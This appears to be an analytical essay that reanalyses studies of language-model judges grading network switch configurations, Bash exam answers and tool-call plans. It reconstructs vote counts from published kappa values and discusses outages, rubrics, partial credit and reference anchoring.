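The five models that wrote the commands were Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote for three switch operating systems: Cisco NX-OS, Arista EOS and Huawei VRP. With five use cases, that makes 75 combinations of model, vendor and use case. The researchers ran all 75 in random order, ten times, for a total of 750 runs.

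The judges were small models from three makers: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran at temperature zero, and a majority vote decided each verdict. No judge graded its own output, but each came from the same maker as one of the writing models, so the judges may have favored outputs from their own model family.

The newer benchmark counts a configuration as correct if at least two of the three judges passed it, and none of the commands were run on a switch. The same group had run a smaller test on virtual Cisco switches a year earlier. In *Net2d-LLM*, Menezes, Bitzki and Kreutz applied model-written commands for access and trunk ports, inspected the logs and checked that machines could reach each other. The commands from all four models worked.

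### The published agreement figures

Of the 750 runs, 66 ended in a technical failure, 50 of them because Claude Opus 4.6 became unavailable from the seventh round on. The researchers set aside another 17 because a judge malfunctioned. In the remaining 667 runs, the panel passed 655 configurations and failed 12.

Menezes and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' κ, first on all 667 runs and then only on runs in which the votes reduce to "correct" or "incorrect". The second calculation leaves out runs in which one judge reported a "structural" problem while the other two voted "correct".

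| Vendor | All judged runs | Splits | κ | Binary subset | Splits | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco NX-OS | 234 | 69 (29%) | −0.109 | 165 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Arista EOS | 232 | 73 (31%) | −0.104 | 162 | 3 (2%) | 0.244 |
| Huawei VRP | 201 | 83 (41%) | −0.046 | 156 | 38 (24%) | 0.134 |
| All three | 667 | 225 (34%) | −0.077 | 483 | 41 (8%) | 0.197 |

Huawei has the most splits in both calculations. The second calculation excludes 184 runs (the researchers also give the number as 183) and has 184 fewer splits, so every excluded run was a split. On Cisco, the exclusion removes all 69 splits and leaves only unanimous runs, so Menezes and colleagues advise caution about the resulting κ of 1.000.

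κ doesn't rank the vendors consistently. Over all the judged runs Huawei has the highest κ of the three, while in the binary subset it has the lowest.

### Working back to the votes

The paper doesn't report how many votes in each group were rejections, but its figures are enough to calculate them. With three judges and two possible verdicts, Fleiss' κ simplifies to:

κ = 1 − s / (r × (1 − r/3n))

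Here n is the number of runs, s the number of splits, and r the number of rejecting votes. For Huawei's binary subset, n is 156 and s is 38. The published κ of 0.134 implies that r is 49, because 48 would give 0.118 and 50 would give 0.149.

These 49 rejecting votes also show that the panel split two to one on each of the 11 Huawei configurations it failed. Each of the 38 splits has at least one rejecting vote, and a second in each of the 11 failures brings the total to 49. If all three judges had rejected just one of the 11 and there were still 38 splits, there would have been 51 rejecting votes and κ would have been 0.164.

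For Arista, the published κ of 0.244 depends on only four rejections among 486 votes. Two configurations received one rejection each, and a third received two and failed. If one of the two judges who rejected the third configuration had passed it, κ would have dropped to −0.006. Because one vote can change κ this much, the published value is very weak evidence of how well judges agree on Arista commands.

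For Cisco, all 495 votes in the binary subset were passes, so κ is undefined (0/0). The software may have supplied the published 1.000 as a default. The judges agreed on every run in the subset, but with no fail votes, these runs don't show whether the judges would agree that a Cisco configuration was wrong.

The same method reproduces the published κ for each of the five use cases to three decimal places, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. The reconstruction implies that all 12 failures recorded in the 667 runs were two-to-one votes, so in each case one of the three judges found the "incorrect" configuration acceptable.

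In an earlier trial of 72 runs with this software, by Menezes and colleagues, a panel voted three to none to reject each of DeepSeek's three attempts to set an IPv4 address on a Huawei device.

### What made κ negative

The same calculation over all 667 runs gives 237 rejecting votes. Comparing each rejection with the votes of the other two judges on the same configuration gives 474 comparisons. The other judge also rejected the configuration in 24 of them, or 5%. The rate expected by chance is about 11.8%, the share of all votes that were rejections.

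Menezes and colleagues attribute the negative κ to prevalence. They argue that because most verdicts are passes, chance agreement is high, and even moderate disagreement pushes κ below zero. They conclude that the negative values are not direct evidence of inconsistent judging.

Prevalence alone can't explain a negative κ. When rejections are rare, κ is sensitive to a few votes and often small, but it falls below zero only if the judges' rejections coincide less often than expected by chance. At a confirmation rate of 11.8%, κ would have been 0. Rare rejections also limit how far below zero κ can go. On Cisco, no second judge confirmed any of the 69 rejections, and κ was −0.109, the lowest value possible with that many rejections. A reader could mistake this value for roughly chance-level agreement.

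The negative Fleiss' κ is more likely to have arisen because one judge cast most of the rejections than because the judges avoided rejecting the same outputs, which they had no obvious reason to do. Fleiss' κ counts unequal strictness as disagreement, so it can turn negative even if the judges vote independently. In this case, the judge that cast most of the rejections may have been malfunctioning rather than strict.

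### The judge that returned error messages

The 17 runs that the researchers set aside were first counted as mistakes by the writing models. In those runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 had returned an error about login credentials instead of a verdict, and the software stored the error message as a "structural" finding against the configuration. Correcting this lowered the number of failed configurations from 29 to 12.

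The correction may have missed some runs with error messages. The number of passes stayed at 655, so the panel had failed all 17 runs. But an error message could not fail a configuration alone, because two passing votes would outvote it. The published vote averages imply that each of the 17 runs had exactly two votes against it, presumably the error and one real rejection. If Claude Haiku 4.5 returned an error while the other two judges passed the configuration, the run would still count as correct, with one "structural" vote against it. The 184 runs missing from the binary subset have exactly this result.

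Several other figures point the same way:

- Claude Opus 4.6 completed 100 runs, all before it became unavailable, and received one unfavourable vote out of 300. Grok completed all 150 and received 51 out of 450, although the panel failed only one of its configurations.
- The outage cost Claude Opus 4.6 50 runs. The other four models would have had about 200 runs in the same period. The 184 excluded runs and the 17 known errors make 201.
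- These 201 runs are spread almost evenly over the five use cases, with between 39 and 42 in each. Real objections would probably be more common for some use cases than for others.
- None of the 75 combinations passed all ten times with the same number of favourable votes. Menezes and colleagues suspect uncertainty in the judges, but this is also what would happen if one judge stopped working in the seventh round.

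Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both run on Anthropic's service, so a single problem with the account or the provider could have stopped both. This is an inference from totals. The individual votes, which the researchers have published in the project's repository, would confirm or refute it.

If the inference is right, the 225 splits, the κ of −0.077 and the 5% confirmation rate mostly reflect an outage. In that case, the binary subset is a better guide to how the judges differ, though not for the reason the researchers give. In that subset, judges confirmed only 24 of 106 possible rejections (23%), though chance would predict about 4%.

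The gap between vendors also widens, with splits falling from 29% to zero on Cisco and from 41% to 24% on Huawei. The 17 runs with known errors fit this pattern, because the two working judges presumably disagreed in each of them, and 16 were Huawei runs and one was an Arista run.

When running a panel, it helps to store a failed reply as a missing verdict, which Krippendorff's α can handle. It also helps to plot each judge's rejection rate over time, since the chart makes it easy to spot a judge that starts rejecting every configuration halfway through an experiment, which is hard to see from a single κ.

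### Calibrating the trunk prompt

In a pilot, the judges graded the VLAN settings too literally. The researchers changed the prompt so that the judges would accept equivalent commands for the trunk port, and kept the new prompt fixed for the main experiment.

This use case is easy to misread because vendors use different terms for the same VLAN setting. The DSM uses the term "untagged" VLAN. Cisco's manual sets it with `switchport trunk native vlan 5`. Huawei's *Fat AP and Cloud AP V200R019C00 Command Reference*, which covers wireless access points, calls it the "default" VLAN and sets it with `port trunk pvid vlan 5`. *ce switchport module*, a manual for the automation tool Ansible, equates the "pvid" of a Huawei trunk with the native VLAN. A judge that looks for the word "native" or "untagged" could reject a correct Huawei line.

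A judge can also be too generous. Huawei's command sets the default VLAN but doesn't add the port to it, which takes a second command, `port trunk allow-pass vlan`. A judge that treats the Cisco line and the first Huawei line as equivalent wouldn't notice if the second command were missing.

The DSM may also be ambiguous. In an example from the group's earlier work, Menezes and colleagues list VLAN 20 as both a tagged VLAN and the untagged one. A switch normally sends its native VLAN's traffic untagged, so a literal judge could object to any configuration written for that description.

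After the calibration, the trunk port had the highest κ of the five use cases in the binary subset.

| Use case | Correct, of 150 runs | Failed by the panel | Splits in binary subset | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access port | 132 | 1 | 10 of 98 | 0.056 |
| Trunk port | 135 | 3 | 5 of 98 | 0.358 |
| IPv4 interface | 130 | 6 | 11 of 100 | 0.314 |
| IPv6 interface | 127 | 1 | 5 of 91 | 0.148 |
| Dual-stack interface | 131 | 1 | 10 of 96 | 0.055 |

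Menezes and colleagues suggest that the calibration made the grading more consistent. That is plausible, but the table only weakly supports it. The judges disagreed about as rarely on the IPv6 interface, which had no such calibration, as on the trunk port. κ is lower for the IPv6 interface because two judges rejected the same configuration only once, compared with three times for the trunk port. The table also compares different use cases, whereas the best test would be to grade the same trunk configurations with the old and new prompts.

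Similarly, the trunk port had the most correct runs partly because it lost few to technical failures. Among the graded runs, the panel of judges failed 3 of 138 trunk configurations but only 1 of 133 access configurations.

### Why Huawei might have more splits

The benchmark doesn't establish whether judges disagree about Huawei's commands because they know them less well. Menezes and colleagues did not measure how much documentation or how many examples exist for each vendor, or test what the judges knew about each language.

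The Huawei configurations were also worse. Counting technical failures, 76.0% of Huawei runs produced a correct configuration, compared with 93.6% for Cisco and 92.4% for Arista. Huawei accounted for 11 of the 12 configurations that the panel failed. Much of the difference came from deepseek-chat, which was correct on every Cisco and Arista run but often left out required settings or returned unusable output for Huawei. Incomplete configurations give judges more to disagree about, even if the judges are equally proficient in all three languages.

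Disagreement over the grading rules is another possible cause. In the 72-run trial, the panel passed all 36 Cisco configurations but only 24 of the 36 Huawei ones. Menezes and colleagues report that the most notable fault was the lack of an explicit command to turn the port on. Huawei's *S310 V600R022C10 Configuration Guide*, which covers one series of switches, states that a port is on by default. On such a switch, a configuration without that command would work unless somebody had turned the port off.

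Under the later benchmark's rule for such cases, judges should assume nothing about the switch's earlier state and accept a vendor's default only if the DSM states it explicitly. A judge that applies the rule strictly would fail the shorter configuration, while one that draws on knowledge of the default might pass it. The split would then come from a difference in the judges' knowledge of Huawei or in how strictly they apply the rule. The Cisco example avoids this issue because it ends in `no shutdown`. Eleven of the benchmark's 12 failures were omissions, but the paper doesn't break them down by the missing setting.

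Huawei is also a doubtful example of an obscure tool. In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) studied a chatbot that 105 engineers used while building and running a large demonstration network for a 2025 exhibition in Japan. The GPT-4.1 chatbot could run commands to inspect devices but not to change their settings. It was given no list of valid commands, so it relied on its training. It ran 1,427 commands on equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Huawei and A10 Networks, and 213 of them (14.9%) failed because of syntax errors. Nakamura and Eguchi note that all four vendors' command documentation is available and was probably in the model's training data.

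The 14.9% covers the four vendors together, so it doesn't show whether the model was worse at Huawei's commands than at Cisco's. Public manuals also don't guarantee many worked examples, and Cisco may well have more of them. Arista's language closely resembles Cisco's, so judges could apply much of what they know about one to the other. Comparing the three vendors may therefore be closer to comparing two command languages, with Huawei as the only example of the second.

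The number of runs also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Huawei's 156 runs in the binary subset repeat at most 25 combinations of writing model and use case. If a model leaves out the same line every time, one questionable omission can produce up to ten splits. The difference between 38 splits and none is too large to dismiss, but it could come from a few recurring configurations.

Devices without public configuration documentation fit the description of obscure tools better, and Nakamura and Eguchi report that their chatbot often wrote faulty configurations for such devices. That finding concerns writing commands, not grading them, but judges would be in a similar position if they had to grade commands for these devices without a manual. The three-vendor benchmark included no such devices.

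## Agreement on Bash exam answers of rising difficulty

The three-vendor benchmark used the same tasks in different command languages. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* instead covers a single language, with questions of rising difficulty from a Bash exam at the University of Vigo in Spain. Four language models and three instructors graded the same 1,200 student answers. The abstract reports that agreement "declined consistently" as the questions got harder, but the detailed results don't show a steady decline for any of the four models.

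### The exam and its four levels

Second-year computer engineering students took the exam after four weeks of teaching. They had 90 minutes to complete 16 exercises without notes, and each exercise was worth 0.25 to 1.25 points. The three instructors graded every answer without seeing one another's marks. Their rubric listed accepted solutions to each question, common mistakes, and the deduction for each mistake.

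The judges were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each graded the answers once with the rubric and once without it, in steps of 0.05 points.

Every question belongs to one of four levels. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *CogTax*, rate a command on how much a student has to understand to use it and on how much it can change the system. The higher rating sets the level. They give an example for each:

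- **Level 1, reading information:** `ls --inode more/less/cities1 link_cities1` lists two files with the numbers that identify them on the disk.
- **Level 2, basic changes:** `mkdir -v more more/less` creates a directory and another one inside it.
- **Level 3, structural operations:** `wc -l states galicia/pairs >> galicia/heads` counts the lines in two files and adds the counts to the end of a third.
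- **Level 4, advanced system management:** `cut -f1,4 spain/cities | grep "[02468]$" | sort > spain/filters/secondfilter` takes two columns from a file, keeps the lines that end in an even digit, sorts them and saves the result.

All the commands in the four levels are common and have public manuals. The Level 1 command `finger`, which looks up a user, is probably less familiar than the Level 4 command `kill`, which stops a program. The judges' prompts also contained course materials. Because the exam varies the complexity of commands rather than how well documented they are, it doesn't directly test the claim that judges disagree more about obscure tools.

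A higher-level answer isn't necessarily harder to grade. A `kill` command may be only two words long, but it counts as Level 4 because the student has to understand how Linux runs and stops programs.

### How closely the models matched the instructors

The intraclass correlation, the study's main measure of agreement, was 0.949 among the instructors, whose marks for the same answer differed by 0.028 points on average. The models' marks were further from the instructors' combined grade.

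| Judge | Correlation, no rubric | Correlation, with rubric | Average error, no rubric | Average error, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.809 | 0.863 | 0.165 | 0.124 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.779 | 0.847 | 0.184 | 0.132 |
| GLM 5 | 0.793 | 0.844 | 0.170 | 0.126 |

The lowest correlation obtained with the rubric (0.844) is higher than the highest obtained without it (0.829). The researchers conclude that the rubric matters more than the choice of model. Their figures support this by a narrow margin. The rubric raised the correlation by 0.051 to 0.068, while the best and worst models were 0.050 apart without it and 0.044 apart with it.

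It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the rubric. The text says that only the rubric prompt included a correct answer, but the printed version of the no-rubric prompt also has a slot for one. If the researchers used the prompt as printed, the judges had a correct answer both times, and the rubric probably made most of the difference. If the text is right, the judges received the rubric and the correct answer together, and the study can't separate their effects. The rubric prompt also adds an instruction to compare the answer being graded with the correct one.

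A rubric may help more with commands than with essays, possibly because a Bash rubric can name specific mistakes, such as a missing flag, while an essay rubric has to describe qualities such as depth of argument. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tried 27 prompts on psychology assignments from three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had their lowest errors with prompts that contained no rubric.

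The human and model correlations aren't strictly comparable because they use different forms of the intraclass correlation. The instructors' 0.949 is ICC(2,1), which counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. The models' figures are ICC(3,1), which ignores it, so a model that marked every answer 0.3 points too low could still score 1. This favours the models only slightly, since weighted κ, which does penalise a constant difference, is at most 0.02 lower than the intraclass correlation for any model. The gap between the instructors and the best model remains on weighted κ, at 0.948 and 0.886 respectively.

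### Agreement at each level

The table gives each model's intraclass correlation with the instructors at the four levels.

| Judge | Rubric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | Yes | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| GPT 5.2 | Yes | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |
| GLM 5 | Yes | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
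| Gemini 3.0 Pro | No | 0.871 | 0.762 | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.820 |
| GPT 5.2 | No | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.728 | 0.820 |
| GLM 5 | No | 0.827 | 0.712 | 0.795 | 0.852 |

No model's agreement with the instructors fell at every step up in difficulty, with or without the rubric. With the rubric, Claude and GLM agreed least with the instructors at Level 2, where GPT agreed most, and Gemini's agreement hardly changed. The four models' average agreement with the instructors when using the rubric was 0.87 at Level 1 and 0.85 to 0.86 at the other levels. Without the rubric, GPT and GLM agreed with the instructors most closely on the hardest questions.

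The instructors awarded students a smaller share of the available marks as the level rose, from about 64% at Levels 1 and 2 to 56% at Level 3 and 49% at Level 4. But a question that is harder to answer isn't always harder to grade, since a wrong answer may be obviously wrong.

Many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. If each level had 300 answers, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.82 to 0.88. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 16 questions average only four per level, and one ambiguous question could affect dozens of answers.

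The drop at Level 2 without the rubric is larger. The rubric also helped most there, raising the four correlations by 0.063 to 0.126, while at Level 4 it made almost no difference for GPT or GLM. The instructors may have had conventions for simple file commands, such as how much to deduct for a wrong path, that the models couldn't guess.

### Partial credit

The models differed from the instructors, and from one another, in how often they gave partial credit. The table shows the counts with the rubric, out of 1,200 answers. The last column covers marks from 50% up to 60% of the maximum, which also count as partial credit.

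| Grader | Zero | Partial credit | Full marks | About half marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors | 350 | 293 | 557 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 327 | 421 | 452 | not reported |
| GLM 5 | 312 | 486 | 402 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 601 | 367 | 181 |
| GPT 5.2 | 213 | 606 | 381 | 121 |

The instructors gave partial credit for about a quarter of the answers, while Claude and GPT gave it for half. Compared with any one instructor, each model must therefore have given partial credit for at least 300 answers that the instructor gave either zero or full marks. Only 14 of Claude's marks fell between 90% and 100% of the maximum, so most of its deductions were not trivial.

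All four models gave fewer zeros and fewer full marks than the instructors. Corsi and colleagues found a similar tendency towards middling marks in the psychology assignments, where the models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low.

According to the paper's text, GPT gave 59 fewer zeros with the rubric, but the paper's table shows an increase from 172 to 213.

An invented example shows how judges can see the same mistake and still give different marks. Suppose the Level 4 command above is the correct answer to a one-point question, and a student leaves out the `$`:

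`cut -f1,4 spain/cities | grep "[02468]" | sort > spain/filters/secondfilter`

The `$` ties the pattern to the end of the line. Without it, `grep` keeps any line that contains an even digit, including one that ends in 98025. One judge might give 0.75 because three of the four steps are right, another 0.5 because the filter is the hardest step, and a third 0 because the saved file is wrong. If the rubric deducts 0.5 for this mistake, all three should give 0.5.

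But a rubric can't list every mistake. Another student might write `>>` instead of `>`, which appends the output to an existing file instead of overwriting it. If the rubric doesn't mention this, the judges again have to decide for themselves how many points to deduct. The exam prompts allowed partial credit for answers that showed understanding "despite minor errors", but left the judges to decide which errors were minor.

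Judges of mathematical proofs have the same difficulty. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of grades in one rubric category and 95% in the other. A language model agreed with the graduate assistants on 67% and 82%, respectively. When the assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. The model often found the same errors as the assistants but gave a lower grade, probably because the line between a "major" and a "minor" error is partly subjective. It also sometimes marked down proofs that took a different approach from the instructor's solution, which would be a serious fault in a judge of commands.

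Agreement also tends to fall when judges have more grades to choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers. Its κ with the reference grades was 0.51 with only two categories, "correct" and "incorrect", and 0.34 with five. Its most common error was to confuse "partially correct" with "correct". Some of the decline would occur with any finer scale, because there are more ways to disagree. The five categories also include labels such as "irrelevant" and "contradictory", so they measure more than partial credit.

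Some disagreements in the Bash exam came from missing context. A student might create a directory called `copies` where the reference solution has `backup`, then correctly use `copies` in a later question. The instructors could see what the student had done, but the models graded each question separately and sometimes marked the later answer wrong because the path didn't match. Showing the judge the earlier answers would solve part of this problem, while improving only the later question's rubric probably wouldn't.

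### What the exam shows about agreement between models

The Bash study compares each model with the instructors but not with the other models. The researchers offer the individual grades only on request, so outsiders can't calculate agreement between, for example, Gemini and Claude without requesting them.

The published totals set a lower limit on some of the disagreement. Claude gave partial credit on 180 more answers than Gemini did, so on at least that many (15%) it gave partial credit where Gemini gave either nothing or full marks. The published percentages imply that there were 87 students, of whom GPT failed 33 and GLM failed 42, so these two judges must have disagreed about whether at least nine students passed.

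Two models that agree equally well with the instructors don't necessarily agree with each other. If their marks have correlations of r₁ and r₂ with the instructors' marks, the correlation between the two models must lie in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With the rubric, the ordinary correlation with the instructors was 0.888 for Gemini and 0.867 for Claude. The correlation between the two models could therefore be anywhere from 0.54 to almost 1. It would be 0.77, lower than either model's correlation with the instructors, if their departures from the instructors' marks were unrelated, and higher if they tended to make the same mistakes. The problem with paths from earlier questions could cause such shared mistakes, since all four models lacked the same context.

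In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, Jukiewicz (2025) had 18 models each score 6,081 programming answers from an introductory course as 0, 0.5 or 1. Agreement between pairs of models (κ) ranged from about 0.20 to 0.74 and was highest between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from OpenAI.

Jukiewicz also compared each model with the teachers and with the most common grade among the 18 models. These are the intraclass correlations for three of them:

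| Judge | With teachers | With the most common model grade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.470 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 0.378 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.365 | 0.672 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini agreed about equally with the teachers, but GPT-5 agreed much more with the other models. Of all 18 models, Claude Haiku 3.5 agreed most with the teachers and second-least with the most common grade. The teachers were more lenient than every model and gave full marks to 63% of the answers, so a lenient judge such as Claude Haiku 3.5 had an advantage in matching them.

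These judges also disagreed about partial credit. GPT-4o mini gave half marks to 51% of the answers and GPT-4.1 nano to only 4%, so they must have disagreed on at least 47%. Much newer models also differed widely in how often they gave partial credit in the Bash exam, although current models may differ less than these two, which are small and old.

### Judges of comments on Bash

In *Bash-Commenter*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write comments that explain Bash code. Grading a comment requires much of the same knowledge as grading a command. To choose a judge, the researchers compared five models with human experts on 100 samples.

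| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83% |

With only 100 samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97% for DeepSeek-R1 and 74% to 89% for Qwen2.5-72B, so the exact order of the five is uncertain. The judges rated correctness, completeness and naturalness from 1 to 4, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether agreement required identical ratings. Human raters in a larger evaluation had a Fleiss' κ of 0.71, which isn't comparable with these percentages.

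As in the Bash exam, there are no figures for agreement between the models. If each sample counts as either a match or a mismatch with the experts, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 both matched the experts on at least 82 samples, and on at least four others only one of them did. The two judges therefore agreed with each other on 82% to 96% of samples. The same calculation gives 67% to 99% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

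Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 to grade comments from four systems on 200 single-line commands. It was slightly stricter than the human raters. For each system, the share of comments it rated 3 or 4 for correctness was 2.5 to 3 percentage points lower than the human share, but it ranked the systems in the same order. DeepSeek-R1 had also helped select Bash-Commenter's training data, which might have made it favour that system's comments. The ratings show no sign of this, since the gap between its share and the human share was 3 points for Bash-Commenter, at least as large as for the other three systems.

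## Why judges may disagree more about obscure tools

Judges may disagree more about obscure tools, but the studies of commands described so far don't establish this. In *A Reproducible Semantic Benchmark for Multivendor DSM-to-CLI Translation*, judges split most often on Huawei's commands, which also had the most faults. The Bash exam varied the difficulty of the questions rather than the documentation, and agreement with the instructors didn't fall steadily as the questions got harder.

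At least six causes could produce more disagreement about an obscure tool, and they predict different things.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The judges don't know the tool's flags and have to guess | Splits cluster on unfamiliar flags, and giving the judges a manual removes most of them |
| The judges have no reference command | Giving them one reduces splits, even without a manual |
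| The tasks are harder | Judges split just as often on equally hard tasks for well-known tools |
| More of the commands are half right | Splits fall when the rubric states the deduction for each fault |
| The requests are ambiguous | Judges agree on what a command does but not on what the user wanted |
| The share of good commands is different | The gap between tools shrinks or reverses when each tool has the same mix of good and bad commands |

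These causes tend to occur together. If a tool has few public examples, the model that writes the commands will probably also do worse, so more commands will be half right and fewer will be good. Counting disagreements alone can't separate the causes.

### Guessing about an unfamiliar flag

Imagine a little-known backup program called snapkeep. A user wants to see which backups older than 30 days it would delete, without deleting any yet, and a model writes:

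`snapkeep prune --older-than 30d --dry-run`

Many programs use `--dry-run` to simulate a command without changing anything. The equivalent flag in snapkeep is `--preview`, and the program stops with an error when it reaches `--dry-run`.

One judge passes the command because it looks like many others that work, while a second fails it because it doesn't recognize the flag as one of snapkeep's. The second verdict is correct, but not because that judge has more information about the tool. Neither verdict would have changed if the model had written `--preview`.

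The manual would settle both cases. A reference command would help less, because a judge given a reference with `--preview` still can't tell whether `--dry-run` is another name for the same flag. Such mistakes were common in the first drafts of KaliBench, the test of security tools.

How often two judges disagree depends on both their knowledge and how they guess. Suppose half of the commands are correct, and each judge has learned the relevant flags for some of the commands, independently of the other judge. Each judge grades those commands correctly and either passes all the others or fails all the others.

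| Commands whose flags each judge knows | Agreement if one judge guesses "pass" and the other "fail" | Agreement if both guess "pass" | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 91% | 55% |

If one judge passes commands it doesn't know and the other fails them, they disagree on every command that neither knows, so agreement falls as the tool becomes more obscure. If both pass unknown commands, they agree on all the commands that neither knows and disagree only when one knows that a command is bad and the other doesn't. In that case, agreement falls at first and then recovers as the tool becomes more obscure, and it is as high for judges that know almost nothing about the tool as for judges that know it well.

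In this example, κ does distinguish the two situations. When both judges guess "pass" on commands they don't know, κ is 0.82 if they know 90% of the commands and 0.05 if they know 10%. Specific agreement on rejections falls from 90% to 10%. Real judges are less uniform than this, but two models trained on much the same public text could easily both tend to pass whatever looks normal.

### Tool calls with and without a reference

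*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a shared default of this kind when it tested judges on tool calls, which resemble commands. To make tool calls, a model picks functions from a list, fills in their named arguments and puts the calls in order. The benchmark has 3,808 such tasks, in fields such as IT support and energy grids. Each task offers 8 to 19 functions, and a correct plan uses two to five of them. Five models wrote plans, and six judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: its choice of functions, its arguments, the order of its calls, and whether it covered the whole request.

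The judges scored every plan twice, once with a reference plan and once without, and the prompt described all the available functions both times. The researchers had generated these functions for the benchmark, so the judges presumably didn't know them from training. The task was therefore similar to grading the use of obscure tools with their documentation provided.

The judges still disagreed when the prompt included the reference. Pairwise κ ranged from 0.225 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B) to 0.606 (QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B), with an average of 0.419. This disagreement can't come from not knowing which functions and arguments exist, because the judges could look them up in the prompt.

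When the reference was removed, average percent agreement rose from 79.1% to 92.6%, and κ rose to 0.559. Agreement should have fallen if the lack of a reference caused judges to disagree. Verma and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt, which told judges without a reference to give full marks by default. This shared default was not detectable from κ, perhaps because the judges mostly departed from it on the same obvious faults.

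Comparing the judges' marks with an independent standard does reveal the default. A program scored each plan against the reference, and the researchers calculated *alignment*, which is 100% minus the average gap between the judge's marks and the program's. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the program's average mark. The next table covers plans written by Llama 3.3 70B at three levels of difficulty.

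| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for every plan | 96.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Six judges without the reference | 94.5–95.7% | 90.7–92.2% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Six judges with the reference | 89.0–96.6% | 86.5–93.6% | 82.2–87.5% |

Without the reference, none of the six judges did noticeably better on these plans than a judge that never read them. The judges did better on plans from weaker models. On SmolLM3-3B's hard plans, they reached an alignment of 69.0% to 73.3%, compared with the 65.5% that giving full marks for everything would have produced.

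This matters for one of the study's main findings, that alignment fell about 1.5 times as fast with difficulty when judges had no reference. Much of that fall would have happened without any judging, because the plans got worse as the requests got harder while most of the marks stayed high.

When Verma and colleagues changed the default from full marks to half marks, alignment on the hard requests rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's plans but by only 0.4 for Llama 3.3 70B's. Assuming that an answer is right causes the most grading errors when answers are often wrong, as is likely with an obscure tool.

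The program is also an imperfect standard. A human annotator who checked 480 of its marks agreed with 92.7% of them overall, but with only 82.5% of those for arguments. In most of the disputed marks, the program had penalised extra arguments that the function accepts, much as a strict grader of commands might penalise a harmless extra flag.

### When a reference makes a judge worse

Averaged over all difficulty levels, the reference lowered alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all of Gemini's drop was in its marks for the order of calls, where alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%.

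Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges rely too heavily on the reference. In one of their examples, a user asks for the bacterial growth rate in a contaminated cheese, a safe storage temperature, and the shelf life at that temperature, but the plan never calculates the shelf life. With the reference, Gemini rated the order of the remaining steps as logical and gave it full marks. Without the reference, it gave half marks, though it flagged a repeated call and missed the omitted one.

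Verma and colleagues also gave judges a reference plan from an unrelated task. QwQ-32B's alignment was almost the same as with no reference, so the irrelevant plan apparently had little effect on its grading. Gemini's alignment on hard requests was 78.9% with either the right reference or the wrong one, and 84.6% with none. They take this as proof that Gemini anchors on any reference it is given. The prompts may explain this more simply. If only the prompt without a reference told judges to give full marks by default, adding any reference, right or wrong, also removed that instruction.

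References can still help with difficult material, despite the averages. On the hard requests, GPT-5.4 did better with the reference for four of the five models that wrote plans. With commands, the main risk is that a reference shows only one of several right answers. For example, a judge given one of Politis's four equivalent OSPF configurations as the reference might mark down the other three.

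### Half-right commands and unwritten rules

Most of the disagreement in the tool-call study was about partial credit. For both the pair of judges with the highest κ and the pair with the lowest, at least one judge gave a half mark in about 95% or more of the disagreements.

In the published counts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B, the pair with the lowest κ, gave identical marks 70% of the time. They agreed on 73% of verdicts if only full marks count as a pass, and on 97% if half marks also count. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether an answer deserved full credit, and few were about whether it deserved any.

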